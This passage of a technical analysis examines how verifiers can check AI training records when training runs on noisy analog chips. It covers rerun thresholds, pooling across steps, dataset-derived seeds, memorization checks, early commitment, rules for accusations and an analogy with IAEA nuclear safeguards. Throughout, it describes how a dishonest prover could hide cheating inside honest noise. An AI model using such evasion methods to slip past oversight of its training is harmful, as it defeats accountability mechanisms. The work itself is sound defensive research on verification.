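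A network that amplifies a cheat's rounding errors also amplifies honest noise, so a prover who declared 32-bit training and used 16 bits might not stand out as clearly as the comparison with 10% noise suggests. Lee added random noise of one part in 10,000 to the output of every layer in a 32-bit run, and only 3 of 10 lower-layer gradients kept a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the noise-free gradient. With noise of one part in 1,000, only one did, and half of the 10 pointed more than 90 degrees away. Ren and colleagues' photonic core had an error of about 5% of a typical output in large matrix products, fifty times the larger of Lee's two noise levels. An honest prover who trained a network like this on such a chip could have lower-layer gradients with almost no relation to the verifier's rerun.

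The amplification varies between models. On the same prompts, the language model Qwen3.8-27B had cosine similarities of 0.67 to 0.93 in its lowest layers. In Gemma-4, blocking the gradient along one path through three middle layers made the lower-layer gradients much less sensitive to noise and improved the trained model. Lee tested the sensitivity on only five prompts and the blocking on one training task, but the result suggests that a prover and a verifier could agree on a training method that keeps honest noise small before they set a threshold.

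These findings also limit what a verifier can learn from *OVIG*'s test of 16-bit arithmetic. The prover in that test had declared 32-bit training, where honest error is tiny. Most large models train in bfloat16, where honest error is greater, and *OVIG* did not test a prover who declared bfloat16 and used 8 or 4 bits. Its tests of honest updates also compared mostly gradients from the last layers, where precision errors are usually smallest. Checking the lower layers could make undeclared low precision easier to detect, but honest error may also be larger there.

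A prover using an analog chip could save time by reading each result fewer times than it declared. Averaging repeated readings reduces random noise but takes longer. Suppose the declared number of readings gives an error of 8%, and the verifier accepts 12% to allow for noisier chips. The prover can then let the error grow by half. Random error varies inversely with the square root of the number of readings, so the prover could take fewer than half of the declared readings and still pass against an exact digital rerun.

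## Extra checks that make up for a wide threshold

If honest errors range from 8% to 12% of the update, a verifier who accepts everything up to 12% leaves a typical prover room for a deviation of 6.6%. But that check uses only the distance between one record and one rerun. A verifier can learn more by rerunning a step several times, by combining the differences from many steps, or by checking things that don't depend on how precisely a chip calculates.

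### Rerunning one step several times

Suppose again that a typical honest distance of 10% consists of two independent random errors, one from the prover's chip and one from the verifier's, each 7.1% of the update. Averaging n reruns of the step shrinks only the verifier's error, so the honest distance, as a percentage of the update, becomes

√(50 + 50/n)

This gives 10% for one rerun, 8.7% for two and 7.9% for four, and it never falls below 7.1%.

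The shorter distance doesn't expose a cheat, because the verifier still doesn't know how noisy the prover's chip was. Repeats are more useful for measuring the verifier's own noise, since two reruns of the same step on one chip differ only by that noise. In the million-weight example, the verifier can measure it to within 0.07% from a single pair of reruns. Only the prover's noise is then uncertain, so the verifier can lower the threshold from 12% to about 11%, which cuts the room for a deviation from 6.6% to 4.7%. Further repeats add almost nothing unless the errors in different weights are strongly correlated.

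A prover who secretly trained on an exact digital machine would still have a margin of about 8.5%, down from 9.7%, because the threshold allows for noise that isn't in the record.

Repeated runs don't help a verifier that uses an exact digital machine, because the machine has no noise to measure. They help most on the prover's own chip, where the systematic error also cancels, provided the chip has not drifted and still has the calibration tables it used in training.

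### Pooling the differences from many steps

Suppose the verifier reruns 100 steps, each from its own recorded checkpoint. For each step, it finds the difference between record and rerun for every weight. It then averages the 100 sets of differences and measures the length of the result. Independent random errors mostly cancel, so for honest training this length falls from 10% of an update to 10%/√100, or 1%.

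A deviation that pushes the weights the same way at every step does not cancel out. With 1% noise left after pooling, a steady push of 3% gives a pooled length of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2%. If the prover's chip were a fifth noisier than expected, honest training would give only 1.2%, so the push would still be detectable. Pooling reduces the effect of an uncertain noise level by the same factor as the noise itself, so the largest steady deviation that this uncertainty could hide falls from 6.6% to about 0.7%.

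The verifier has to average the differences themselves, not their lengths. A 3% push makes each length about 10.44%, so the average of 100 lengths is also about 10.44%, well below a threshold of 12%. Averaging more lengths only gives a more precise estimate of the same 10.44%.

Alimoğlu found the same effect in his tests of language-model answers. His fixed threshold caught 3 of 29 fabricated answers with one rerun of each, and 2 of 29 when he used the median distance over five reruns. One fabrication reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles. Its distance from a correct answer was 0.115, below the threshold of 0.608, because the distance measured whether two texts were about the same topic.

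Auditing more steps has the same weakness if the threshold stays where it is. Nguyen and colleagues show that a prover who fabricated a share s of the training segments passes k random checks with a probability of at most (1 − s)^k. If the prover fabricated 10% of the segments, 29 checks catch it at least 95% of the time. This assumes that every fabricated segment fails when the verifier checks it. If it fails only with probability q, the prover passes with probability

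(1 − sq)^k

With half the segments fabricated and q at 1%, a verifier who made 29 checks would miss the cheating 86% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues calibrated tolerances for an image classifier whose training didn't repeat exactly on a GPU. The tolerances ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights moved in a segment. In one of their simulated frauds, the prover stopped training after 35 steps of a 50-step segment. The segment still passed because its error was 58% and the tolerance was 65%.

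Averaging differences over many outputs can work when the verifier knows well how large honest differences are. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to check whether a company serving a language model is using the one it declared. The company and the verifier share a random seed, so the verifier can calculate which token should come next and score how far the company's choice falls short of it. More than 98% of honest tokens match exactly. One token is too little evidence, but the average over 300 tokens separated a model compressed to 4 bits from the declared one almost perfectly. Honest scores varied more when the company could have used either of two GPU types, which made a small change in the sampling settings hard to detect for one of the two models tested. Analog chips would make honest scores vary much more than the two GPU types did.

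Pooling fails against deviations that average out. Suppose a prover leaves out a random 31% of each batch, and the batch is large enough that this changes each update by only 6.6%. The missing examples differ at each step, so the deviations point in unrelated directions and pooling shrinks them along with the noise. The pooled length rises from 1% to 1.2%, in the same proportion as for a single step, and the record passes. Pooling also has trouble catching a prover who reuses the previous step's gradient, because most of the resulting deviations cancel over neighbouring steps. These deviations have little lasting effect on the weights, so a customer might not care much about them, but an inspector who wants to know where the computing time went would.

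Systematic error doesn't average out either. Suppose the honest 10% error includes a systematic part of 5%, known to within a fifth of its value. The pooled honest error then has a length of about 5.1%, and the verifier has to accept up to about 6.1%. A steady push of 3% at right angles to the systematic error brings the length to 5.9%, so it passes. Much of the error on the photonic core that Ren and colleagues built seems to be systematic, so pooling would probably work poorly on such a chip until the verifier had measured its fixed errors separately.

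Pooling needs no extra computation if the verifier was already going to rerun 100 steps. With a fixed budget, it is better to rerun more steps than to repeat the same ones. Rerunning 25 steps four times each leaves a pooled honest error of 1.6%, compared with 1% for 100 steps rerun once. It also helps to choose neighbouring steps, because a push is more likely to keep its direction over them. The noise from reading the weights off an in-memory chip largely cancels too, since each checkpoint is the end of one step and the start of the next. However, the prover would have to store many more checkpoints.

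### Constraints on the whole record

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check each other's use of AI chips, from security features on the chips to interviews with staff. One uses sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre does, but it also needs a way to confirm what the declared computing was. For this, Baker and colleagues combine reruns of randomly chosen parts of that computing with constraints that a genuine record should meet.

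The reruns test whether the declared training produces the recorded results. The constraints are meant to make it impractical to produce such a record without doing the training. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which constraints would be enough. The table lists several, with a judgement about how analog noise would affect each.

| Constraint | What it makes harder | Probable effect of analog noise |
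|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights and data order that the verifier can recompute | Choosing a start or an order to suit the finished model | Small, because the verifier recomputes both digitally |
| Activations (the values passed between layers) and gradients that a rerun reproduces | Records that are right only in the final weights | Large, because these values are noisy too |
| Results produced in a fixed order or at set times | Rewriting the record later | None |
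| No abrupt jumps in the weights | Joining parts of different runs | Small while the noise is much shorter than the update |
| Performance that follows the usual trends for the model's size and training | Inventing checkpoints | Moderate, because the trends have to come from analog runs |
| Code with the structure of gradient descent | Loading results computed elsewhere | Small for the digital parts, unclear for code that controls the analog devices |

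If the verifier can also account for nearly all of the prover's chips, the prover has little computing capacity left to search for a false record that passes. This matters more with a wide threshold, because more false records would pass.

In the code check, the verifier runs the training code in three separate pieces, which compute the loss, the gradient, and the new weights. The verifier can then replace the prover's gradient calculation with one it knows to be correct. A digital rerun of analog training makes this replacement anyway.

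Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier either remove the cause of honest variation between runs or model the variation statistically. Modeling works as long as the variation doesn't hide the signs of cheating. They report that hardware randomness was small by comparison in some training experiments, all on GPUs. The verifier can't remove the cause on analog chips, so it can only use the statistical model.

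Random data order is the most promising constraint for noisy hardware. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) derives the random seed from the dataset. The prover computes a hash of each example, a short code that changes completely if the example changes at all. It then hashes these codes together with a number it chooses, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. The resulting seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the examples, and the verifier can recompute it exactly.

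Making the order of the training examples depend on the dataset would defeat many forgeries that a wide threshold lets through. With 10% noise, a prover could otherwise replace one example in a batch of 200 after training and expect the record to pass. With this check, replacing that example changes the order of all the others, so the recorded updates no longer match the batches that the verifier reruns. A forgery that would have caused small deviations in a few steps now causes large deviations in almost every step.

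A prover who planned the fraud in advance could still derive the order from a false dataset and add other data during training. The method also doesn't work as it stands for reinforcement learning, where the dataset isn't known in advance because the model generates it during training. For data that arrives in large blocks, the prover can compute a new seed for each block.

### Testing for a particular deviation

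Baker and colleagues also list the constraint that changing or replacing one component of the training, such as the data or the weights, should have the expected effect, but they don't specify a procedure. One possible version would help detect missing examples, which pooling can't do.

Suppose the declared batch consists of ten microbatches. While rerunning the step, the verifier computes each microbatch's gradient separately, which takes about the same computation as the whole batch. It can then work out how the update would change without, for example, the seventh microbatch. If the prover left that microbatch out, the difference between the record and the rerun should have a component in the direction of that change.

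The advantage comes from measuring error along a direction chosen in advance. If the errors in a million weights are independent and their total length is 10% of the update, the error along any one such direction is typically 10%/√1,000,000, or 0.01%. In a very large batch, leaving out a tenth of the examples might change the update by only 3.3%. A threshold of 12% would miss that change, but the change is 330 times the noise in the relevant direction. The verifier also doesn't need to know the noise level precisely.

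The same test can check for a single example. In a batch of 200 where each example contributes 5% of the update's length, a record that lacked a declared example would fall short in that example's direction by 5% of the update's length. A prover who substituted an example with a very similar gradient could still pass.

These figures are calculations, and real errors would be less favourable. A chip makes its errors while computing the examples' gradients, so the errors may partly point the same way as those gradients, and a change in a laser's brightness affects all the gradients together. Still, the test only has to distinguish a contribution that is present, perhaps a few percent too large or too small, from one that is absent, which should be possible on hardware much too noisy for a tight threshold. A prover who computed all the examples at undeclared low precision would pass. One who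 trained on extra data would also pass, because the verifier wouldn't know in which direction to look.

### Whether the model remembers its recent data

Choi and colleagues also introduced a check that needs no reruns. Language models do slightly better on text they have just trained on than on similar text they haven't seen. For a training example d and a checkpoint W, the researchers measured

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

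Held-out examples are ones the prover kept out of training. If the record is true, M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d and then fade gradually. This pattern appeared in a language model with 124 million weights, with checkpoints every 1,000 steps, and in several models from the Pythia family, whose developers also publish the exact order of the training data.

The check detected invented checkpoints in a simulated fraud, even when the recorded loss looked normal. It also detected a record joined from two training runs, because the model after the join had not memorized any of the data from before it.

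The verifier can also estimate how many declared examples the prover skipped. It ranks the held-out examples by their jumps in M and finds the range that contains the lowest tenth. Hardly any examples the model trained on should fall in that range, but about a tenth of the skipped examples should, because the model never saw them. If 2% of the declared examples fall in that range, at most about 20% were skipped. In tests with 5%, 50% and 95% of the data missing, this estimate consistently separated honest segments from those with missing data. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new checks take about 1.3% of the original training computation when the verifier samples 1% of the data.

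The estimate is an upper limit and does not prove that anything is missing, so Choi and colleagues suggest rerunning suspicious segments to confirm it. On analog hardware, however, a segment with missing examples may still pass a rerun with a wide threshold, so the verifier would do better to follow up with the test for missing microbatches.

Choi and colleagues note that the verifier can't measure how well the model remembers data that the verifier doesn't know about, so the check misses undeclared additions. But in their experiments, reruns detected additions equal to 50% of a segment's data from the same source, or 5% from a different source. Their methods still can't handle small additions, small changes to the weights or online learning. The memorization effect was stronger in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

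Later work has supported the underlying idea. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models change during training, reports that early experiments on Pythia suggested the order of the data didn't affect what the models memorized, but better methods later showed that the models memorize more of the data they see late in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) found that finished language models retain detectable traces of the order of their training data. But according to *Position*, attempts to tell whether a particular text was in the Pythia models' training data did barely better than guessing. Choi and colleagues' check depends on averages over many examples and on checkpoints saved soon after the model saw them.

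The memory check did badly against small, deliberate changes. *OVIG* simulated a prover who wanted to change a language model's answers to 100 chosen inputs. With no check, 86% of the attempts succeeded. The figure was still 86% when a version of the memory check was the only constraint, but *OVIG*'s comparison of gradients reduced it to zero. This tested one component of Choi and colleagues' protocol on its own, in an area they had said the protocol didn't cover.

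The zero success rate probably wouldn't hold under a much wider tolerance. In that experiment, manipulation strength ranged from 0 to 1, and the gradient comparison allowed a strength of about one millionth. If analog noise forced the verifier to widen its limits a thousandfold, the allowed strength would rise to about one thousandth, above the practical ceiling of one ten-thousandth that *OVIG* suggests. When the verifier reran 2,000 steps at a time and compared weights instead of gradients, every attempt on the language model succeeded.

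The memory check should carry over to analog hardware fairly well. The verifier can calculate the losses on a digital machine from the recorded weights, and noise in the weights should affect the loss on trained and held-out examples about equally. Nobody has shown this on an analog chip, and today's demonstrations are poorly suited to testing it. Ren and colleagues' network trained on all 200 data points at every update, so no data point had been used more recently than the others. Choi and colleagues expect models trained for many passes over a small dataset to need a different version of the check.

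### Statistics from every step

Reruns cover only a sample of the training. Nguyen and colleagues' SciCheck adds a test that covers all of it, based on a few statistics that the prover records at each step. The most useful was the effective signal, which they calculate from the entries of the gradient:

E = (average entry)² / (average squared entry)

E is high when most entries share a sign, and low when positive and negative entries cancel. The verifier trains a reference model by the declared procedure and averages E over that run. It rejects any prover whose average E is below a cutoff γ, set at 0.4 times the reference average.

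The test targets provers that reverse the sign of some gradient entries. If a prover reverses a share f of them at random, the average entry is multiplied by 1 − 2f while the average square stays the same, so E is multiplied by (1 − 2f)². Reversing 10% of the entries reduces E to 64% of its original value, and reversing 30% reduces it to 16%. In the experiments, the test caught every run with 30% or 50% of the entries reversed. At 10%, it caught no runs on two of the three networks and 29% of runs on the third.

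Noise in an honest analog run would have little effect on E. Independent errors raise the average squared entry but hardly change the average entry, so errors ε times as long as the gradient divide E by 1 + ε². An error of 10% lowers E by about 1%. An honest run would fall below the cutoff only if its errors were more than about 1.2 times as long as the gradient.

But the test adds little to a rerun. Reversing 10% of the entries moves the gradient by about 63% of its length, which a rerun would catch even at a threshold of 12%. The test helps mainly with tampering in steps that the verifier doesn't rerun, and then only if the prover reports the statistics truthfully. Nguyen and colleagues tried statistical detectors on fabricated runs that copied the statistics of real training with some noise added. Given one fabricated and one honest run, the detectors picked the fabricated one at most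 56% of the time, which is close to guessing. Nguyen and colleagues credit the reruns with most of the accuracy on the attacks they tested.

The whole verification also took 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources needed to train the model again, mostly because of the reference run. The reruns took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. The networks had at most about 500,000 weights. On analog hardware, a verifier might also use the reference run to measure reproduction error.

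### Fixing the record before the audit

On hardware that repeats its results exactly, each step has one correct result, so if a checkpoint fails and the prover offers a different version, one of the two must be wrong. On an analog chip, even an honest prover gets a different result each time it repeats a step, so a prover can blame noise for a failure and offer another version.

A verifier that accepts new versions of a training record gives a dishonest prover extra chances. If a false record has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of seven versions passes is 52%. The verifier should judge only the record that the prover committed to. If it allows for bad luck, it should rerun more of the committed steps instead of accepting new checkpoints.

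The prover also has to commit before it knows which steps the verifier will rerun, as *OVIG* requires. Nguyen and colleagues describe a weakness in their design, which reveals the choices one epoch at a time. Once the verifier has made its planned number of checks, the prover knows the verifier won't check the rest of the run. They suggest choosing each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the prover can't use earlier choices to predict later ones.

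On noisy hardware, a prover whose record fails could later claim that the chip was running hot, that it had recalibrated the chip halfway through, or that it had averaged fewer readings. So the commitment should cover the chip's identity, its calibration tables, the number of readings and the schedule for transferring weight changes, as well as the weights and data. The verifier would also have to measure the chip's noise independently, because a prover could overstate it from the start. If this narrowed the uncertainty in the noise level from 20% to 2%, the largest deviation that could pass on a chip with an expected error of 10% would fall from 8.9% to about 2.8% of the update.

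A prover could also run a step several times and keep the result that suited it best. With a million independent errors, it would gain almost nothing, because the noise along any one direction is so small. Repeating steps could matter where one shared cause, such as the laser's brightness, produces much of the error. The time constraints that Baker and colleagues propose would limit this. If the prover has to deliver commitments at short intervals, or include a value the verifier has just supplied in each stretch of training, it has little time to repeat steps.

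Alimoğlu's experiments give some idea of how much uncertainty about the audit helps the verifier. He tested a fraudster who knew the rule for setting a separate threshold for each answer. The fraudster had to commit to its answer before the verifier's reruns, so it ran the same task itself to estimate the threshold and how far its answer would lie from those reruns. The rule caught 11 of its 15 fabrications, while the fixed threshold caught none. In 8 of the 11 cases, the fraudster's estimated distance was already above the threshold that the verifier later calculated, so knowing that threshold exactly would not have helped it pass. Only the other 3 depended on a threshold that the fraudster couldn't know in advance. When Alimoğlu let it skip the 5 answers it could tell would fail, the rule caught 6 of the remaining 10.

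Nguyen and colleagues did not implement their commitments, and their simulated fraudsters did not react to the verifier's choices. The case for early commitment when training on noisy hardware therefore rests more on the reasoning above than on tests. Early commitment is also among the precautions that add the least overhead, because the prover publishes only a short code for each group of checkpoints, and the chip's noise doesn't affect it.

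## Deciding when failed checks justify an accusation

A verifier who sets δ from honest reproduction errors has to expect a few honest updates to exceed it. One failed check is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Ten failures may also be weak evidence if a single faulty chip caused them all.

### From one check to a whole audit

Suppose each honest update has a 0.5% chance of failing a check, and the verifier checks 100 updates with independent errors. An honest prover passes every check with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. A verifier who accuses after any failure would therefore falsely accuse about 39% of honest provers.

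To keep false accusations to 1% under that rule, the verifier has to cut the false rejection rate to about 0.01% per check, which requires a wider δ. The increase depends on how predictable the honest distance is. With 10% noise made up of a million independent errors, δ rises only from 10.018% to 10.026% of the update. With 100 independent patterns of error, it rises from about 11.8% to 12.7%, and the largest deviation that could pass on an update with exactly 10% error grows from 6.3% to 7.8%.

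The lower rate is also hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that it is under 0.01%, the verifier needs about 30,000 honest measurements, all below δ. To confirm a rate under 0.5% with the same confidence, about 600 are enough.

The verifier could instead keep the narrower δ and accuse only after several failures. If errors are independent, 1.4% of honest provers fail at least three of 100 checks, and about 0.2% fail at least four. The verifier must therefore require at least four failures to keep false accusations below 1%.

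This leniency also helps dishonest provers. Suppose a prover cheats on 5% of its steps, and checks on those steps always fail. Checks on honest steps occasionally fail too, so about 5.5% of all checks on this prover fail. An audit of 100 steps then has a 99.6% chance of finding at least one failure, but only about an 80% chance of finding four or more.

| Audit | False rejections per check | Honest provers charged | Caught, if cheating on 5% of steps | Caught, if cheating on 1% of steps |
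|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 checks, accuse after any failure | 0.5% | 39% | 99.6% | 78% |
| 100 checks, accuse after any failure | 0.01% | 1% | 99.4% | 64% |
| 100 checks, accuse after four failures | 0.5% | 0.2% | 80% | 6% |
| 200 checks, accuse after five failures | 0.5% | 0.4% | 99% | 18% |

The four-failure rule suits a contract in which the prover cheats to save computation, because small savings are hardly worth the risk and large ones require frequent cheating. It works poorly against a prover who needs to hide one short stretch of training. A wider δ and an accusation after any failure work better in that case, as long as the hidden deviation is large.

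The chance that an accused prover has cheated also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose 1 prover in 100 cheats on 5% of its steps. If the verifier accuses after any failure at the 0.5% rate, only about 2.5% of the provers it accuses have cheated. Under the four-failure rule, about 83% have. If only 1 prover in 1,000 cheats, about a third of those accused under the four-failure rule have cheated.

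A two-stage audit does better. The verifier checks 100 steps and, if any fail, checks 200 new ones, accusing the prover only if at least five of the new ones fail. This would accuse about 0.14% of honest provers and catch about 98% of those who cheat on 5% of steps. An honest prover would undergo 179 checks on average. The verifier has to fix both stages in advance, because a verifier who keeps adding checks until the failure count looks bad will eventually accuse almost anyone.

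These rates depend on an accurate estimate of how often an honest prover fails a single check. If that happens 1.1% of the time, as *OVIG* measured after a change of dataset, the four-failure rule leads to accusations against about 2.5% of honest provers instead of 0.2%. *OVIG* penalises the prover after any failed interval and assumes that 0.5% of honest provers will be penalised. With 25 checks per audit, this assumption requires a failure rate of about 0.02% per check, and confirming that would take roughly 15,000 honest checks without a failure.

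### When failures share a cause

All these figures assume that one honest failure doesn't make another more likely. This assumption is doubtful on analog hardware, since one chip may compute every step in the audit.

Suppose 1 honest prover in 50 has a chip that has drifted so far that a quarter of its updates fail, while everyone else's updates always pass. The average false rejection rate is still 0.5%. But the provers with drifted chips fail about 25 checks out of 100, so the four-failure rule accuses practically all of them, or 2% of honest provers. That is about twelve times the figure for independent errors. Raising the requirement to ten failures would still accuse almost all of them.

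Repeating the test on the same chip doesn't help. Suppose the verifier's own chip has drifted. Random noise puts the record and the rerun 8% of the update apart, and the drift adds a fixed error of 9% at right angles to the noise. The distance is then

√(8² + 9²) ≈ 12.04%

which just exceeds a threshold of 12%. A second rerun on that chip contains the same fixed error and will probably land at about the same distance. A verifier who treated three such failures as independent would calculate a chance of 0.005³, or 1 in 8 million, for an honest prover. In fact the second and third failures add almost no evidence.

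If a check fails because the verifier's chip drifted, a rerun on another machine will probably pass. But if the prover's chip drifted during training, the error is in the record, and reruns on every other machine will tend to fail. Only a rerun on the prover's own chip, in the state it was in during training, could cancel the error.

A committee of verifiers, like the one in *OVIG*, protects an honest prover from faults in the verifiers' hardware. If five members with separate chips each wrongly rejected 0.5% of honest intervals, and their errors were independent, a majority would wrongly reject about one in 800,000. But all five compare their reruns with the same record, so a fixed error in the record could make them all reject an honest prover's work.

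*OVIG* also has a formula for a run that already exists. If R of its K intervals would fail and the verifier samples q of them, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − C(K − R, q) / C(K, q)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 5 of 500 honest intervals would fail and the verifier samples 25, the chance is about 23%. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* makes a similar calculation for a fixed honest run in which independent random draws decide which steps to check. The only randomness in these calculations is the choice of steps, so they hold even if the errors have a common cause. But they describe one run on one set of hardware. The next honest prover's chip might have no failing intervals, or fifty.

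When the verifier calibrates on many chips, it should count how many chips fail repeatedly instead of pooling all the checks into one average.

### What to do before accusing

Honest failures can come in groups, so a group of failures should start an investigation rather than lead straight to an accusation. The verifier should first preserve the committed record and its own reruns so neither side can change the evidence.

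The next step is to retest on other hardware. An exact digital machine is best if the verifier has the resources to use one, because any remaining distance then comes from the prover's side. Reruns on a second analog chip are less conclusive, but they can show whether the verifier's first chip was at fault.

The verifier should then recalibrate by running known honest steps on the chip where the checks failed. If those steps fail too, the earlier results from that chip are invalid, including any passes that relied on the same threshold. If they pass, the verifier should examine the prover's device, starting with the chip details the prover committed to before the audit.

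| Result of the retests | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The record fails on the verifier's first chip but passes on a digital machine and on a second chip | A fault in the verifier's first chip |
| The record fails on every outside machine but passes on the prover's chip with its saved calibration tables | A fixed error in the prover's chip |
| The record fails everywhere, including on the prover's chip | Cheating, a change in the chip since training, or a setting that the prover did not record |

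A pass on the prover's chip isn't enough to clear the prover, who controls the chip and could have adjusted it to produce the recorded result. The verifier should also run steps of its own choosing on the chip and compare the results with exact calculations. A chip that makes large errors only on the disputed steps is suspicious.

The prover should then have a chance to explain, and the verifier should look for explanations it can test. If the prover blames a two-day cooling fault, the verifier can select other steps from the committed record and rerun them. Steps from those two days should show similar errors, and steps from the week before should not. If the prover claims it averaged fewer readings than usual, the errors should be larger but still random, so the test for missing microbatches should find nothing.

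An accusation is justified when the failures exceed a limit fixed in advance, persist on independent hardware, and remain after the verifier has tested the plausible innocent causes. Even then, the evidence supports only the charge that the declared training on the declared hardware did not produce the recorded updates. It doesn't show why, since a wrong random seed in the record or an unreported software update could cause the same failures as fraud. If the tests don't distinguish these causes, the verifier should report the run as unverified, and the contract or treaty should define the consequences.

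An accusation is easier to test if it concerns one operation instead of a whole run. Yao and colleagues apply this idea to neural-network computations on GPUs. A result becomes final after a short period in which it can be challenged. If it is challenged, the two sides narrow their disagreement step by step from the whole network to a single operation. Then either the system checks that operation's error against the largest error that the rules of digital arithmetic allow, or a committee votes using measured thresholds. The arithmetic check takes little work and never rejects a correct calculation, but it can miss real deviations. The committee can apply a tighter limit, though doing so takes more work.

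Analog chips have no equivalent arithmetic limit, because random noise has no strict maximum. Only the committee's approach applies to analog chips, and it depends on how well the committee knows their errors.

### Who pays for each mistake

In a commercial dispute, the prover pays for a false accusation and the customer pays for a missed cheat. *OVIG* puts the honest prover's expected payoff at

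(1 − η)R − C − ηL

where η is the chance that an honest prover fails the audit, R is the fee, C is the cost of training and L is the penalty. Compared with an audit that never makes mistakes, the prover loses η(R + L) on average. With a hypothetical fee of $100 and a penalty of $490, this is about $3 at *OVIG*'s assumed η of 0.5%. If each of 25 checks had a false rejection rate of 1.1%, η would be about 24% and the expected loss about $143, more than the fee. Honest provers would refuse the work, leaving the customer with those who expected to gain by cheating.

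False rejections also raise the deposit needed to deter cheats. A deposit deters cheating only to the extent that a cheat is more likely than an honest prover to lose it, so *OVIG* divides the gain from cheating by the difference between those two probabilities. Its published deposits seem to leave out the honest prover's 0.5% chance, because they match about $24 divided by the audited share, plus the committee's fee. Subtracting the 0.5% from the audited share would raise the deposit for a 5% audit from about $490 to $550 and double the deposit for a 1% audit. A deposit can also pay for the investigation, and a customer who loses a dispute could refund the prover's costs.

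Under a treaty, money can't so easily make up for a false accusation or a missed violation. A falsely accused state may face sanctions, lose trust in the inspectors or leave the agreement. A missed violation harms the other states, which may have limited their own AI development because they believed everyone was complying. The accuser may also be a rival with reasons to exaggerate a failed check, or to use an investigation to learn about the accused state's chips.

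Some of these consequences favor a low threshold and others a high one, so a treaty needs two limits. A fairly low limit can trigger retests and questions, while a formal charge should require a much higher one. The low limit is workable only if an investigation carries little stigma, which is more likely if investigations are routine.

### How nuclear inspectors handle measurement error

Nuclear inspectors already work with a distinction of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful use, and the IAEA (2022) defines its statistical methods in a safeguards glossary. Its inspectors compare the amount of material that a plant's books show with the amount that is physically there. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For*, a glossary entry, gives the difference as

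MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock at the end.

At nuclear sites that hold countable items, such as fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other value needs investigation. In plants that handle loose powder or liquid, inspectors expect a nonzero MUF because every measurement has some error. Exact GPU replay resembles counting items, since any mismatch is a reason to investigate, while analog training resembles measuring powder or liquid, since some mismatch is expected.

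For bulk plants, the IAEA combines the errors of the individual measurements into σ, the standard deviation of material unaccounted for (MUF). It usually treats a difference as statistically significant if it lies more than 2σ or 3σ from zero, depending on the false-alarm rate it wants. It gives 1% as an example of a suitable rate. If the errors are normally distributed, two-sided limits of 2σ produce false alarms about 4.6% of the time, and limits of 3σ about 0.3%.

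Just as a dishonest prover can hide behind reproduction error, a diverter can remove material and let the loss show in the books, hoping it will pass for measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. If σ is 3 kilograms of plutonium, an alarm at 3σ requires a difference of 9 kilograms, but the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. A loss of 8 kilograms would trigger the alarm only about 37% of the time.

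The IAEA's common verification levels are 20%, 50% and 90%, which it uses to decide how many items to check. The basic formula is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of falsified items that would add up to the amount of concern. If a prover cheated on 25 of a training run's 500 intervals, the formula gives 5, 14 and 44 checks for the three levels. If the prover cheated on only one, the verifier would have to check 450 intervals to have a 90% chance of finding it. The formula assumes that checking a falsified item always reveals it. The IAEA notes that the real detection rate can be lower, as it is when a prover's deviation sometimes falls below δ.

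The 1% is the rate at which tests raise false alarms, not the rate of false accusations. The IAEA keeps it low to limit how many differences its inspectors have to investigate. Even so, 100 independent tests at that rate would produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time.

An inconsistency in the records, or between the records and what inspectors observe, is a discrepancy. Inspectors look for an innocent or otherwise satisfactory explanation. If they find none, the IAEA may determine that declared material is missing. A significant difference in the material balance is a possible anomaly, meaning an unusual condition that might result from diversion. If a sample contains falsified items, the IAEA can make a follow-up sampling plan, similar to the second stage of the audit described above.

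IAEA inspectors may check the calibration of a plant's instruments. Under comprehensive safeguards agreements, the agency reports its results to the state, usually within 60 days of an inspection, and lists any discrepancies and whether it has resolved them. If the state's explanations and the routine inspections don't give it enough information, the IAEA can carry out a special inspection after consulting the state. If a state denies inspectors access they are entitled to, that is itself a possible anomaly. A training verifier could likewise treat a prover's withholding of a chip or its calibration tables as a possible anomaly, but not as proof of a false record.

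The comparison with nuclear inspection has limits. Inspectors can weigh the same container again, which reduces random error, although the IAEA warns that repetition doesn't reduce systematic error. A training verifier can repeat its own calculation, but that doesn't reduce the noise already in the prover's record. Diverted plutonium also stays missing from the accounts, so many small diversions add up over time. Training records have no such running total, because each interval is checked from the checkpoint before it, even if a hidden deviation has altered that checkpoint.

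The IAEA also estimates measurement errors by comparing plant operators' and inspectors' measurements of the same items, often over many inspections, and separates random from systematic error for each facility and method. Nobody has such a record of paired measurements for analog training. The IAEA's sampling plans also start from an agreed quantity of concern, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Treaty negotiators would have to choose an equivalent for training, and it isn't obvious whether they should measure it in hidden computing time, forbidden data or changes to the finished model.
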